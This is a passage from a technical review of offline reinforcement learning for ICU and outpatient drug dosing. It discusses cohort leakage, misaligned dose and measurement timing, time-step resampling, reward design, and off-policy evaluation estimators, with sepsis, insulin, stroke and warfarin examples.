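Researchers choose their cohorts after seeing the complete records, which can let information from the future into the data. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, start each record up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis, when clinicians could not have known which patients would develop it. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, keep only the last intensive care stay of each hospital admission, although staff cannot know at the time that a stay will be the last. A policy trained on such a group may still work, but it will be used on a different group of patients.

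The end of the episode matters just as much when the reward depends on survival. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports 21% mortality within 90 days of admission in its MIMIC-III sepsis cohort. Sun and Tang report 5.9% in a cohort from the same database. The cohorts differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition of survival. Sun and Tang give the survival reward to a patient who is alive at discharge or at the end of the record, which lasts at most 80 hours. A patient who dies on day ten can therefore count as a death in one study and a survivor in the other. A 90-day window includes that death, but it also credits or blames a dose for events many weeks later.

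### What the state leaves out

The usual algorithm for sorting patients into groups starts from randomly chosen centres, so the groups depend partly on chance. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starts. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The data and learning algorithm were the same throughout, so at most one policy can be right in the states where they disagree.

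If the state omits the current dose, the policy can recommend stopping a vasopressor abruptly or jumping to the highest dose level. Habli and colleagues raise this possibility for the AI Clinician, and add that some fluid losses are not entered in the electronic record. The software might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it.

The most serious omissions concern how ill the patient is. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so if the state captures severity poorly, treatment looks harmful. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that doctors had hardly ever tried. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies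 in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias against aggressive treatment and reduced it with a different learning method. The bias may also help explain the no-drug policy's high score.

### The timing error

For about a decade, most researchers in this field paired measurements with the wrong doses. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) describes the mistake. Emory University, where Tang works, has also published an account of it.

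The usual program divides a patient's record into time windows, then summarises the measurements and totals the doses in each window under the same index. The learning algorithm treats the summary as what the doctor knew when choosing the dose. But the summary is complete only at the end of the window, after the patient has received the dose.

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 75 mmHg until 05:00, when it drops to 55. At 05:15 a doctor starts a vasopressor at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and by 06:00 the pressure is back at 75. The average pressure from 04:00 to 08:00 is 70. Later the doctor lowers the dose and then stops the drug.

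| Measurements from | Mean pressure | Dose in the mistaken pairing | Dose in the corrected pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 75 | None (00:00–04:00) | 0.20 (04:00–08:00) |
| 04:00–08:00 | 70 | 0.20 (04:00–08:00) | 0.10 (08:00–12:00) |
| 08:00–12:00 | 78 | 0.10 (08:00–12:00) | None (12:00–16:00) |

The mistaken pairing teaches the algorithm that a doctor who sees a pressure of 70 gives a dose of 0.20. The doctor actually saw 55, and the drug helped raise the average to 70. Jeter and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a four-hour block could hide a collapse in blood pressure that was treated and reversed within it, leaving a normal pressure recorded alongside a vasopressor dose.

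The mistake matters in use because a live policy must choose each dose from earlier measurements. At 08:00, it uses the measurements up to 08:00 to choose the dose for the next four hours. To correct the training data, the programmer moves each dose back by one index, pairing the measurements from one window with the dose from the next.

Tang and colleagues found the error in about 80% of the papers they examined, including their own earlier work. In simulations based on clinical data, policies with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Simulated mortality did not change under such a policy, but fell by 8–10% once the timing was corrected. The error is easy to miss because test data with the same misalignment inflate the policy's score.

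### What happens when records are cut into equal steps

The corrected pairing also has a weakness. In the table's first row, a doctor appears to give a vasopressor to a patient with a pressure of 75, and the next state has a pressure of 70. The drop prompted the treatment, but this pairing makes it look like a result of the treatment.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens. In the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, staff raised the rate after a high glucose reading 39,342 times, with a median delay of 14 minutes. They cut or stopped the infusion after a low reading 2,049 times, with a median delay of eight minutes. When the researchers divided the records into windows of one to four hours, using the corrected pairing, the reading and the response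 fell in the same window in more than 70% of cases, so the rate change appeared to come before the reading that prompted it. This share rose with the length of the window.

The figure is so high because the delays are short. If windows start at random times, a response that comes 14 minutes after its trigger falls in the same one-hour window 77% of the time, and in the same four-hour window 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many dangerously high and low readings and often merged several rate changes into one.

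To test whether this harms a policy, Frost and colleagues simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies of insulin systems, and modified it so that the dose could be adjusted only at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect policy acted as the clinician and generated ten million steps of data. The researchers kept one copy of the data with its natural timing and resampled others to 10-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps. They trained three offline algorithms on each version, with 50 runs of each, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used in training.

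The two RL algorithms did best when trained on the natural timing, and both beat the simulated clinician. Performance got worse as the steps got longer. With four-hour steps, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the natural timing. When the researchers used the two-hour and four-hour data to estimate the policies' value without trying the policies, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times too high.

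Ten-minute steps hid no detail but caused a different problem. A policy trained on them chooses each dose as if it could be changed ten minutes later. If it can't be changed for two hours, a dose meant to be brief runs for far too long.

The 60% figure does not apply directly to sepsis. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas a real nurse checks more often when a patient looks unwell. The virtual patients also had few measurements to make up for the information lost in averaging. The direction of the result is still a concern. The same team reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records.

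Sun and Tang studied step length in sepsis. Most of the 13 earlier studies they list used four-hour steps, as the AI Clinician did. They processed the same 18,377 intensive care stays with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and kept the rest of the method as similar as they could. They also converted each policy's doses so they could test it on data with any of the four step lengths. Survival was worth 100 points and death 0, so the scores below can be read as estimated survival percentages. The doctors' score was 94.1.

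| Policy's time step | Score on one-hour test data (95% interval) | Score on eight-hour test data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 94.1 (92.2–95.7) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 94.1 (92.5–96.0) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 92.7 (90.7–94.8) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) |

These scores are for the more stable of the two training methods Sun and Tang tried. They conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and steadiest results overall, but the evidence is thin. The four-hour policy has the highest score in one column and the lowest in the other, and the intervals overlap heavily. On the one-hour data, each score has an effective sample size of only about 26 to 50 patients. The discount factor in training was 0.99 per step for every step length, so a reward 80 hours away kept about 45% of its weight with one-hour steps and about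 90% with eight-hour steps. The policies therefore differed in the weight given to later rewards as well as in how often they acted. Every score also comes from resampling records, a method that Frost and colleagues found could be badly misleading.

It may be better not to use a fixed time step. In a semi-Markov decision process, each step lasts as long as the real gap between decisions, and the discount depends on that time. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* shows how to adapt most value-based offline methods to this approach. The insulin dataset of Frost and Harris already has the natural timing it needs. Very few healthcare studies have used the approach, and Frost and colleagues found only one among their 50 that explicitly modelled irregular timing.

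### Choosing the reward

Survival is the most important outcome and is easy to define, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that a single reward at the end makes learning slow and value estimates noisy. Jeter and colleagues also blame the survival-only reward, which did not include blood pressure, for the failure of their reconstructed AI Clinician to learn that low blood pressure calls for treatment.

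The common remedy is to add smaller rewards along the way. Many sepsis studies base these on the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems, or on lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. But these proxies have problems. The SOFA score, for example, rises when a patient starts a vasopressor, because needing the drug is a sign of failing circulation. Rewarding a policy for lowering the score can therefore train it to withhold the drug.

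*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward from an earlier study of when to start vasopressin. The reward adds 1 point for each time step the patient is alive and subtracts 20 for death. It also adds 3 points for a fall in the SOFA score and 1 point each for a fall in lactate, a return of low blood pressure to 65 mmHg, and a reduction in norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor.

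An assessor can find two weak points in this scheme by simple reasoning, without training a policy. Before any bonuses, a patient who dies after 40 steps collects 40 − 20 = 20 points, while one who recovers and leaves after ten steps collects 10. Discounting at 0.95 per step, as Zou and colleagues do, gives 14.7 and 8.0, so the death still scores higher. The scheme also gives a bonus for lowering the norepinephrine dose but no matching penalty for raising it, so a policy could earn the bonus repeatedly by raising the dose and lowering it again. Whether a trained policy would exploit either weakness depends on what the records contain.

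To avoid writing a reward by hand, Tan and colleagues used a large language model to grade the stays of patients with sepsis from 1 to 5, based on their discharge summaries. Grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and 3 to 5 are for survivors with poor, partial or good recovery. Three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries, and the model's grades agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' grades agreed with one another.

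A second network then learned a reward for each time step such that better-graded stays had higher totals. If two stays have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the basic formula for the probability that the first is the better one is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. In training, the researchers gave more weight to pairs with very different grades and to summaries that contained more information about sepsis treatment.

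In the 25,370 stays, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.48 with the number of days free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.38 for a survival-only reward. Its correlation with mortality was a little weaker (−0.57 against −0.64). Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward and checked whether patients did worse the further their actual treatment was from the policy's advice. The two policies had about the same results for mortality, but the one trained on the learned, summary-based reward did better for recovery. It also did better in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the effects were smaller.

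These are associations, as the researchers acknowledge, and severity of illness can produce them. Patients whose doses were far from what a fairly sparing policy advised are often those who needed a lot of treatment, so the finding that they received more fluid and vasopressor is close to circular. Doctors also write the summaries knowing how the patient fared, and may describe the same treatment more favourably when it ended well.

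### Doses that somebody could order

Having only 25 actions keeps the AI Clinician's problem manageable but makes its advice coarse. In Sun and Tang's version of the dose bins, the lowest non-zero fluid level for a four-hour step covers anything up to 500 mL, the next covers 500 to 1,000 mL, and the highest covers 2,000 mL or more, which is too vague for a nurse to set on a pump. The vasopressor level depends on the highest rate in the window, so a brief peak and four hours at that rate count as the same action.

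Leaving out actions can also distort a policy. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than the doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

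Zou and colleagues compared several ways of describing doses for patients in septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. The policy decides whether to give vasopressin and how much norepinephrine to give, up to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In the continuous version, it can choose any dose in that range. In the binned version, it picks one of three, five or ten levels. In the stepwise version, it changes the current dose by a multiple of 0.05, up to 0.1 or 0.2, and the state includes the current dose. The stepwise version is the closest to how staff adjust an infusion, and it prevents the sudden jumps that the binned version allows. In the continuous and binned versions, the dose is always above zero, so the policy can never recommend stopping norepinephrine.

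Zou and colleagues' headline result, an improvement of more than three times, refers to the gain over the doctors' treatment, not the total score. With the detailed reward, the doctors' treatment scored 112 points per patient. Reweighting the records to resemble each policy gave an estimated gain of 6.8 points for the continuous version and 29.5 for the version with ten bins. The second gain is about four times the first, but it raises the estimated total by only 26%, from 112 to 141.5. A recurrent network with ten bins had a larger estimated gain of 43.4 points. Zou and colleagues do not give this estimate for the stepwise version.

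A policy limited to realistic doses can still choose among them unrealistically. In tests with a simpler reward, the ten-bin policy chose the same norepinephrine bin as the doctors 13% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. It recommended vasopressin at 92% of steps, while doctors gave it at 39%. The stepwise policy with a maximum change of 0.1 recommended vasopressin at 12% or 83% of steps, depending on the strength of a training penalty that discourages unusual doses. Clinicians could carry out any of these recommendations, but recommendations that vary this much with a training setting are not yet useful medical advice.

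### Checking the pipeline

An assessor can find many of these faults without judging the learning algorithm. The simplest check is to run a short program that confirms, for every training example, that the latest measurement in the state comes before the first dose in the action. Even one violation needs an explanation. This check catches the timing error, but not the reversal of cause and effect that the corrected pairing can produce. To find that, the assessor can repeat Frost and colleagues' count by listing each abnormal reading that led to a dose change and counting how many fall in the same window as that change. Counting low glucose or low pressure readings before and after averaging shows how many emergencies the averaging has removed from the data.

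The assessor can test the program that processes the real records by running it on invented ones, for which the right answer is known. In these records, staff might always raise the insulin rate 15 minutes after a high reading, and glucose might always fall an hour later. If the processed data show insulin rising before glucose does, the program is at fault. A clinician should also compare a few dozen real records with their processed versions, including some in which the patient deteriorated quickly.

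The assessor can test how much the recommended doses depend on arbitrary choices by changing the random start, the step length and the edges of the dose bins one at a time, retraining after each change, and measuring how often the recommended dose stays the same. Agreement as low as the 26% that Gottesman and colleagues found would be reason enough to stop. The assessor should report the agreement together with the number of records behind each recommended dose.

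Policies that ought to score badly, such as giving no drugs or choosing doses at random, are worth testing. If either scores better than the doctors, the data, the reward or the evaluation is probably faulty. Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on their reward by shuffling the grades among patients. The correlations with outcomes almost disappeared, as they should have.

The assessor can check the reward by totaling the points for every real patient, then reading the records of the patients who died with the highest scores and those who survived with the lowest. Clinicians should be able to explain each of these scores. They can check the actions by rewriting a sample of recommendations as orders, each with a drug, a rate and a duration, and comparing them with the dose the patient was already receiving. The developers should also keep a copy of the test records with the original times,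 because a policy's score on resampled data can hide the damage resampling caused.

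## Estimating a dosing policy's value from past records

The value of the clinicians' dosing policy is simple to estimate because the records already contain its outcomes. Nobody has followed the new policy, and a hospital will not let it dose patients just to test it, so its value has to be estimated with off-policy evaluation.

Reading a policy's value off the Q-function learned in training usually gives too high an estimate, because the policy picks the actions whose Q-values are inflated. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke. Over about 450 training runs, the Q-function estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

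### Four estimators

Importance sampling reweights the patients so that, as a group, they look as if the new policy had treated them. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and μ(a|s) the probability that the clinicians do. A patient's weight is the product of the ratios over all T decisions in the stay:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

With n patients, where patient i has weight wᵢ and total reward Rᵢ, the estimated value is

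V = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose 100 patients each faced one decision, and the new policy always gives the high dose. Doctors gave it with probability 0.25, and by chance 28 patients received it, of whom 21 survived. Each of the 28 has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The plain estimate of survival is 4 × 21 / 100, or 84%, and the weighted estimate is 21/28, or 75%. If all 28 had survived, the plain estimate would have been 112%. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the observed outcomes, but it has some bias in small samples.

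Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses a model instead of weights. It resembles Q-learning, except that the target averages over the actions the new policy would take and does not pick the best one:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

The analyst fits a network to this equation, then averages its predictions over the patients' first states. This method avoids importance weights, which can become extremely large. However, the network has to extrapolate for doses that doctors rarely gave, and its output doesn't show when it has done so.

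The doubly robust estimator starts from the fitted model and corrects it with the weighted records. For one decision it is

V = (1/n) Σ [ V̂(sᵢ) + π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|sᵢ) × (rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where Q̂ is the fitted Q-function and V̂(s) is its average over the new policy's actions. Suppose the model predicts 80% survival on the high dose. It then expects 22.4 survivors among the 28 patients, and there were 21. The correction is 4 × (21 − 22.4) / 100, or −5.6 points, which gives 74.4%. With several decisions there is a discounted correction at each step, weighted by the product of the ratios so far. Given enough data, the estimate is right if either the clinicians' probabilities or the fitted Q-function is right. If no patient had received the high dose, the correction would be zero and the answer would simply be the model's guess.

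| Estimator | What has to be correct | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The clinicians' probabilities | A few enormous weights, and impossible values |
| Weighted importance sampling | The clinicians' probabilities | A plausible value that rests on a handful of patients |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The fitted Q-function | Extrapolation to doses with little data |
| Doubly robust | One of the two | Both failures at once, when overlap is poor |

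All four also require overlap and the absence of unmeasured confounding, neither of which a formula can supply. Overlap means that clinicians sometimes gave whatever dose the new policy would give, in the same kind of patient. To rule out unmeasured confounding, the state must include everything that influenced both the choice of dose and the outcome. An estimator also cannot correct faulty records, such as those that pair a dose with measurements taken after it.

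Clinicians do not record their probabilities of choosing each dose, so the analyst has to estimate μ as well. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, a 2022 paper on sepsis, estimates it from what doctors did in the 100 most similar cases. Small errors in these estimates multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.5 at each of ten steps and the estimate is 0.4, the weight is more than nine times its correct value.

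Outcomes can be missing too. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because their symptoms have got worse. Averaging only the completed questionnaires then makes the treatment look better than it is. They infer the missing score from the patient's next recorded state, which works only if that state contains information about the score.

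The choice of estimator can affect the estimated value more than the choice of policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) valued the same policy at 9.18 by weighted importance sampling and 18.42 by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). The clinicians scored 8.60 and 17.76, so the policy's apparent gain was 0.58 by one method and 0.66 by the other, while the methods differed by more than 9. *Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on public sepsis data and found that the results of RL algorithms varied with the evaluation metric and how the problem was set up. In some evaluations, random baselines beat the trained policies.

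### How many patients match the policy

Suppose the new policy always recommends a single dose, and clinicians choose that dose with probability 0.3 at each of ten steps. The chance that clinicians' doses match the policy's throughout a stay is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. A database of 36,872 intensive care stays would contain about 0.2 matching stays on average, with roughly an 80% chance of containing none. If clinicians choose the policy's dose with probability 0.8 at each step, the expected number of matching stays rises to about 3,960. At the same probability over 20 steps, it falls to about 425.

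Counting decisions instead of whole stays makes the same database look much larger. Pérez-Roig, Fernández-Narro and Sáez (August 2026) used 1,000 states and 25 actions. If each of 36,872 stays contributed ten decisions, there would be an average of about 15 decisions for each combination of state and action. That may be enough to fit a table of transitions, but it does not provide one complete stay in which the patient was treated as the policy would have treated them.

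Most policies give some probability to several doses, so patients match to different degrees. The effective sample size measures what remains after weighting:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for 100 equally weighted patients is 100, but it falls to 3.9 if one patient has 100 times the weight of each of the others. The loss compounds with each decision. If the squared ratio averages 1.5 at each step, ten steps reduce the effective sample size to about 1.7% of the original, or nine patients out of 500.

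Gottesman, Johansson and Komorowski (2019) warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the effective sample size depends on the policy under evaluation, so the number of patients in the database is by itself a poor guide to how much data supports an estimate. The error bounds of Wei and colleagues involve π/μ, the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the clinicians'. They assume an upper limit on this ratio that moves towards 1 as the stay goes on, so the new policy must increasingly resemble the clinicians' own.

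The longer 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues shows what poor overlap does in practice. The researchers trained sepsis policies on 50 random splits of the same data, with rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The unweighted estimates ranged many orders of magnitude beyond those limits. A fitted model gave the learned policy values as high as 70. The clinicians scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 unless stays also became shorter. The weighted doubly robust estimator gave believable numbers and seemed to favour the learned policy, but its typical values for that policy, the clinicians, random dosing and no treatment were close together. The learned policy's possible advantage disappeared when the researchers used weights without a model.

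Poor overlap can also make a very bad policy look good. Suppose doctors treat half of 800 patients with mild illness and all of 200 patients with severe illness. Survival is 95% in the mild group and 50% in the severe group, or 86% overall. For a policy of never treating anyone, weighted importance sampling estimates 95% survival, because it gives weight only to the 400 untreated mild patients and leaves out every severe patient. One warning sign is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.8 here.

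*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes this failure in sepsis and does not use statistical off-policy evaluation, partly because of it. The same failure may also explain why a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most versions of the AI Clinician, whose developers used weighted importance sampling.

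Even a sound average can hide worse performance in some patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluated a policy on 6,928 patients whom its developers had kept out of training. The policy's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale that combines discharge outcomes with changes in illness severity, but the policy did worse in complex cases. An assessor should ask for the effective sample size in each important subgroup, since unusual patients are likely to have the fewest matches.

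### A language-model policy and its two patients

Free-text advice has no π(a|s), so none of these estimators can evaluate it. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict clinicians' doses from a labelled list of the patient's measurements. They restricted its answer to codes for 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid, so that the exact probability of every combination is available. At each decision, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model, and a separate Q-network picks the one with the highest estimated value, giving preference to suggestions on which its two value estimates roughly agree.

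The probability that the system chooses each dose can also be calculated exactly. Let F be the language model's total probability for a given dose and all doses the Q-network ranks below it, and let F⁻ be the total for the lower-ranked doses alone. The system chooses the given dose with probability F⁸ − (F⁻)⁸. For example, if the language model gives the top-ranked dose a probability of 20%, the system chooses it with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Another model writes an explanation after the system chooses the dose, so a persuasive explanation cannot change the dose.

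On 500 test patients, with a discounted reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). FQE also gave a higher value for the system, 0.685 against 0.567.

The effective sample size was 1.9, and by the end of the stays one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues report this and caution that their values are not changes in mortality, but converting the headline value of 0.881 into deaths helps check whether it is plausible. Patients averaged between nine and ten decisions each, and 15% died. If stays kept the same length, a value of 0.881 would require mortality of about 2%, and no change in fluids and vasopressors is likely to save that many patients.

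Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. The estimate for random dosing was −1.498, although no policy can score below −1. A simple network trained only to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from their probabilities accumulated over the stay. The two estimators also differed by 0.10 on the clinicians' policy, nearly as much as the gain estimated with FQE. However, an error common to both policies would cancel when their values are compared.

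The researchers then tested the frozen language model on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, after refitting the other components there. This time they blended each policy with the clinicians' behaviour until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size was at least ten in the patients used to set the blend. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This is better evidence than the first result, but it does not establish any benefit, and the policy tested was much closer to existing practice. The gain in the first hospital did not depend on language, since replacing the language model with a numerical model gave almost the same doubly robust estimate.

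### Confounding by severity

A state that poorly captures how sick a patient is can mislead the evaluation of a policy as well as its training. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) gives early fluid treatment as an example and adds that adjusting for such effects is much harder for a sequence of decisions than for a single decision.

Suppose a state contains 500 milder and 500 sicker patients whom the variables do not distinguish. Doctors give the high dose to 20% of the milder group and 80% of the sicker group. The high dose makes no difference to milder patients, 95% of whom survive, but raises survival among sicker patients from 60% to 70%.

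| | Milder: survived | Sicker: survived | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 95 of 100 | 280 of 400 | 75% |
| Low dose | 380 of 400 | 60 of 100 | 88% |

A learning algorithm trained on these records would recommend the low dose for everyone. Importance sampling would also favor the low dose, because doctors appear to give each dose half the time within the state. But giving everyone the low dose would result in 77.5% survival, compared with 81.5% under the doctors' choices and 82.5% if everyone received the high dose.

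The example also shows how agreement with a policy can be associated with survival without causing it. Patients survived 88% of the time when their doctors happened to follow the low-dose policy and 75% of the time when their doctors departed from it. A graph of mortality against distance from the recommended dose would therefore appear to support the policy strongly, even though the policy causes 4 deaths per 100 patients.

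Adding records from more patients would not help. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves this for single decisions. If a dataset has merged different histories into one record, the value can be recovered in general only if the ratio π/μ for each action is the same for every history in that record. In the example, the ratio for the high dose is 5 for milder patients and 1.25 for sicker ones. When the state includes severity, weighting by these ratios gives the correct value of 82.5%.

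Treatments missing from the records cause similar trouble. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) presents a method that accounts for them. In 500 sepsis stays, the method scored a policy of always giving intravenous fluid at 62.1 and one of never giving it at 68.6, where lower is better. These scores do not show that every patient should receive fluid at every step, but the paper concludes that accounting for unrecorded treatments may change how such policies compare.

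Rhee's stroke study found that severity affected the value estimates through the reward, which depends mainly on disability after three months. The study covers 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals and six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimated the learned policy's value at 0.0069 above the physicians' (p = 0.048). This gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. The E-value, a common sensitivity measure, suggested that only a very strong unmeasured factor could explain away the larger gain.

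Disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information other than treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. After a similar adjustment to the early-deterioration penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29), about 1.5% of the smallest clinically important difference. When disability was measured at one year instead, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

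In an exact evaluation, this subtraction would not affect the comparison, because neither policy can change a patient's condition on arrival and so both lose the same amount. The drop therefore suggests that FQE had not fully adjusted for severity. The comparison is imperfect, because the standard reward also contained extra terms for death and good recovery, and Rhee estimates that the adjustment could remove up to 27% of a real benefit. Adjusting only the final reward took the estimate to −0.0065, another sign that these small gains are unstable. Repeating an evaluation with the predicted outcome subtracted is still an easy test, and an assessor should be suspicious of any gain that disappears.

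### Staying close to recorded practice

Pessimistic methods are designed to avoid the overlap problem during training by discouraging doses with little data behind them, even when their estimated value is high. In a simple version, the algorithm subtracts 2/√n from the estimated value of a dose with n records and selects the dose with the highest score. A dose with an estimated value of 5.0 from four records scores 4.0, so the algorithm selects a dose with an estimated value of 4.5 from 400 records, which scores 4.4.

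The main deep RL methods do this in different ways. Conservative Q-learning lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the records. Batch-constrained Q-learning estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each action, then chooses only among the reasonably likely ones. With a threshold of 0.3, for instance, if the most likely dose has a probability of 50%, the policy can consider any dose with a probability of at least 15%. Implicit Q-learning learns values from recorded actions alone, so it never uses the network's value estimates for doses nobody gave.

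Limiting a policy to actions that clinicians took in similar states can improve its overlap with past records. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) applies this limit to a sepsis policy. The policy's effective sample size on test data was 310, compared with 207 to 245 for the alternatives, which is still small for life-and-death decisions.

A pessimistic policy can miss a better treatment. If doctors hardly ever give the best dose, the penalty rules it out. A very cautious policy just reproduces current practice, so it has a high effective sample size but no advantage over the doctors. In Rhee's comparison on a common reward, none of the three methods produced evidence of a gain over the physicians. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared conservative and batch-constrained policies with plain imitation. All three gave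 more vasopressor at lower blood pressures, as they should, but their confidence intervals overlapped and the evaluation could not establish which was best.

Researchers often report how closely a policy matches clinicians as a result in its own right. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures how often the policy and the clinician agree, what probability the policy assigns to the clinician's action, and how much their probabilities differ overall. These measures help identify strange recommendations, but they cannot show that a policy improves on clinicians, because a policy that copied the clinicians exactly would get a perfect score.

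A policy that stays close to recorded practice can also learn harmful behavior. Staff may stop a vasopressor because a dying patient's family has chosen comfort care. If the record omits that decision, the policy may learn to withdraw the drug from the sickest patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) therefore adds a check that does not depend on outcomes. The check changes a patient's physiological measurements in a controlled way and tests whether the policy's doses respond in line with treatment guidelines.

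### Warfarin, where the records are better

Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but too much of it causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test, the INR, and aim for a result between 2 and 3. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (2024), Petch, Nelson and colleagues trained a policy for these adjustments on data from drug trials.

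The data came from 28,232 patients in the warfarin groups of four international trials that compared warfarin with newer drugs, and included 892,333 pairs of a dose and an INR result. Three trials, with 22,502 patients, supplied the training data, and the fourth, with 5,730 patients in 44 countries, was used for testing. The researchers trained the policy using batch-constrained Q-learning, with time steps that follow the real gaps between visits. The policy chooses among seven sizes of dose change and receives a reward of 1 for each day the INR is in range. The researchers estimated the INR between tests by drawing a straight line from one result to the next.

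Warfarin dosing avoids several of the difficulties of sepsis. Trial staff collected the data carefully, and Petch and colleagues say that the records contain everything doctors routinely use to manage warfarin. Each decision also has its own reward, so nobody has to judge all the decisions in a stay by whether the patient lived. However, the trials randomised patients only between warfarin and another drug. Doctors chose the warfarin doses as usual, so confounding remains possible.

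The researchers compared 903 treatment centres instead of using importance sampling. They tested whether centres whose dosing was closer to the policy's advice had better results, after adjusting for differences between patients, centres and countries. They did the same for a simple published rule, which changes the dose by 10% or 15% according to the INR and briefly stops the drug when the INR is very high.

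| For each 10% more dosing in line with the advice | Learned policy | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time with INR in range | +6.78% | +6.10% |
| Hazard ratio for stroke, embolism or major bleeding (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.81–0.98) | 0.90 (0.83–0.98) |

The abstract gives the learned policy's upper limit as 1.00, but the main text and table give 0.98, which fits the reported p-value of 0.015.

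Centres that dose warfarin well might also provide better care in general. To test this, the researchers looked at patients at the same centres who took dabigatran, a newer drug that needs no such adjustment. If general quality of care explained the result, those patients should have done better too. Their hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.90 to 1.02), which is neither a clear effect nor clearly different from 0.89. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference. The check makes general quality of care a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

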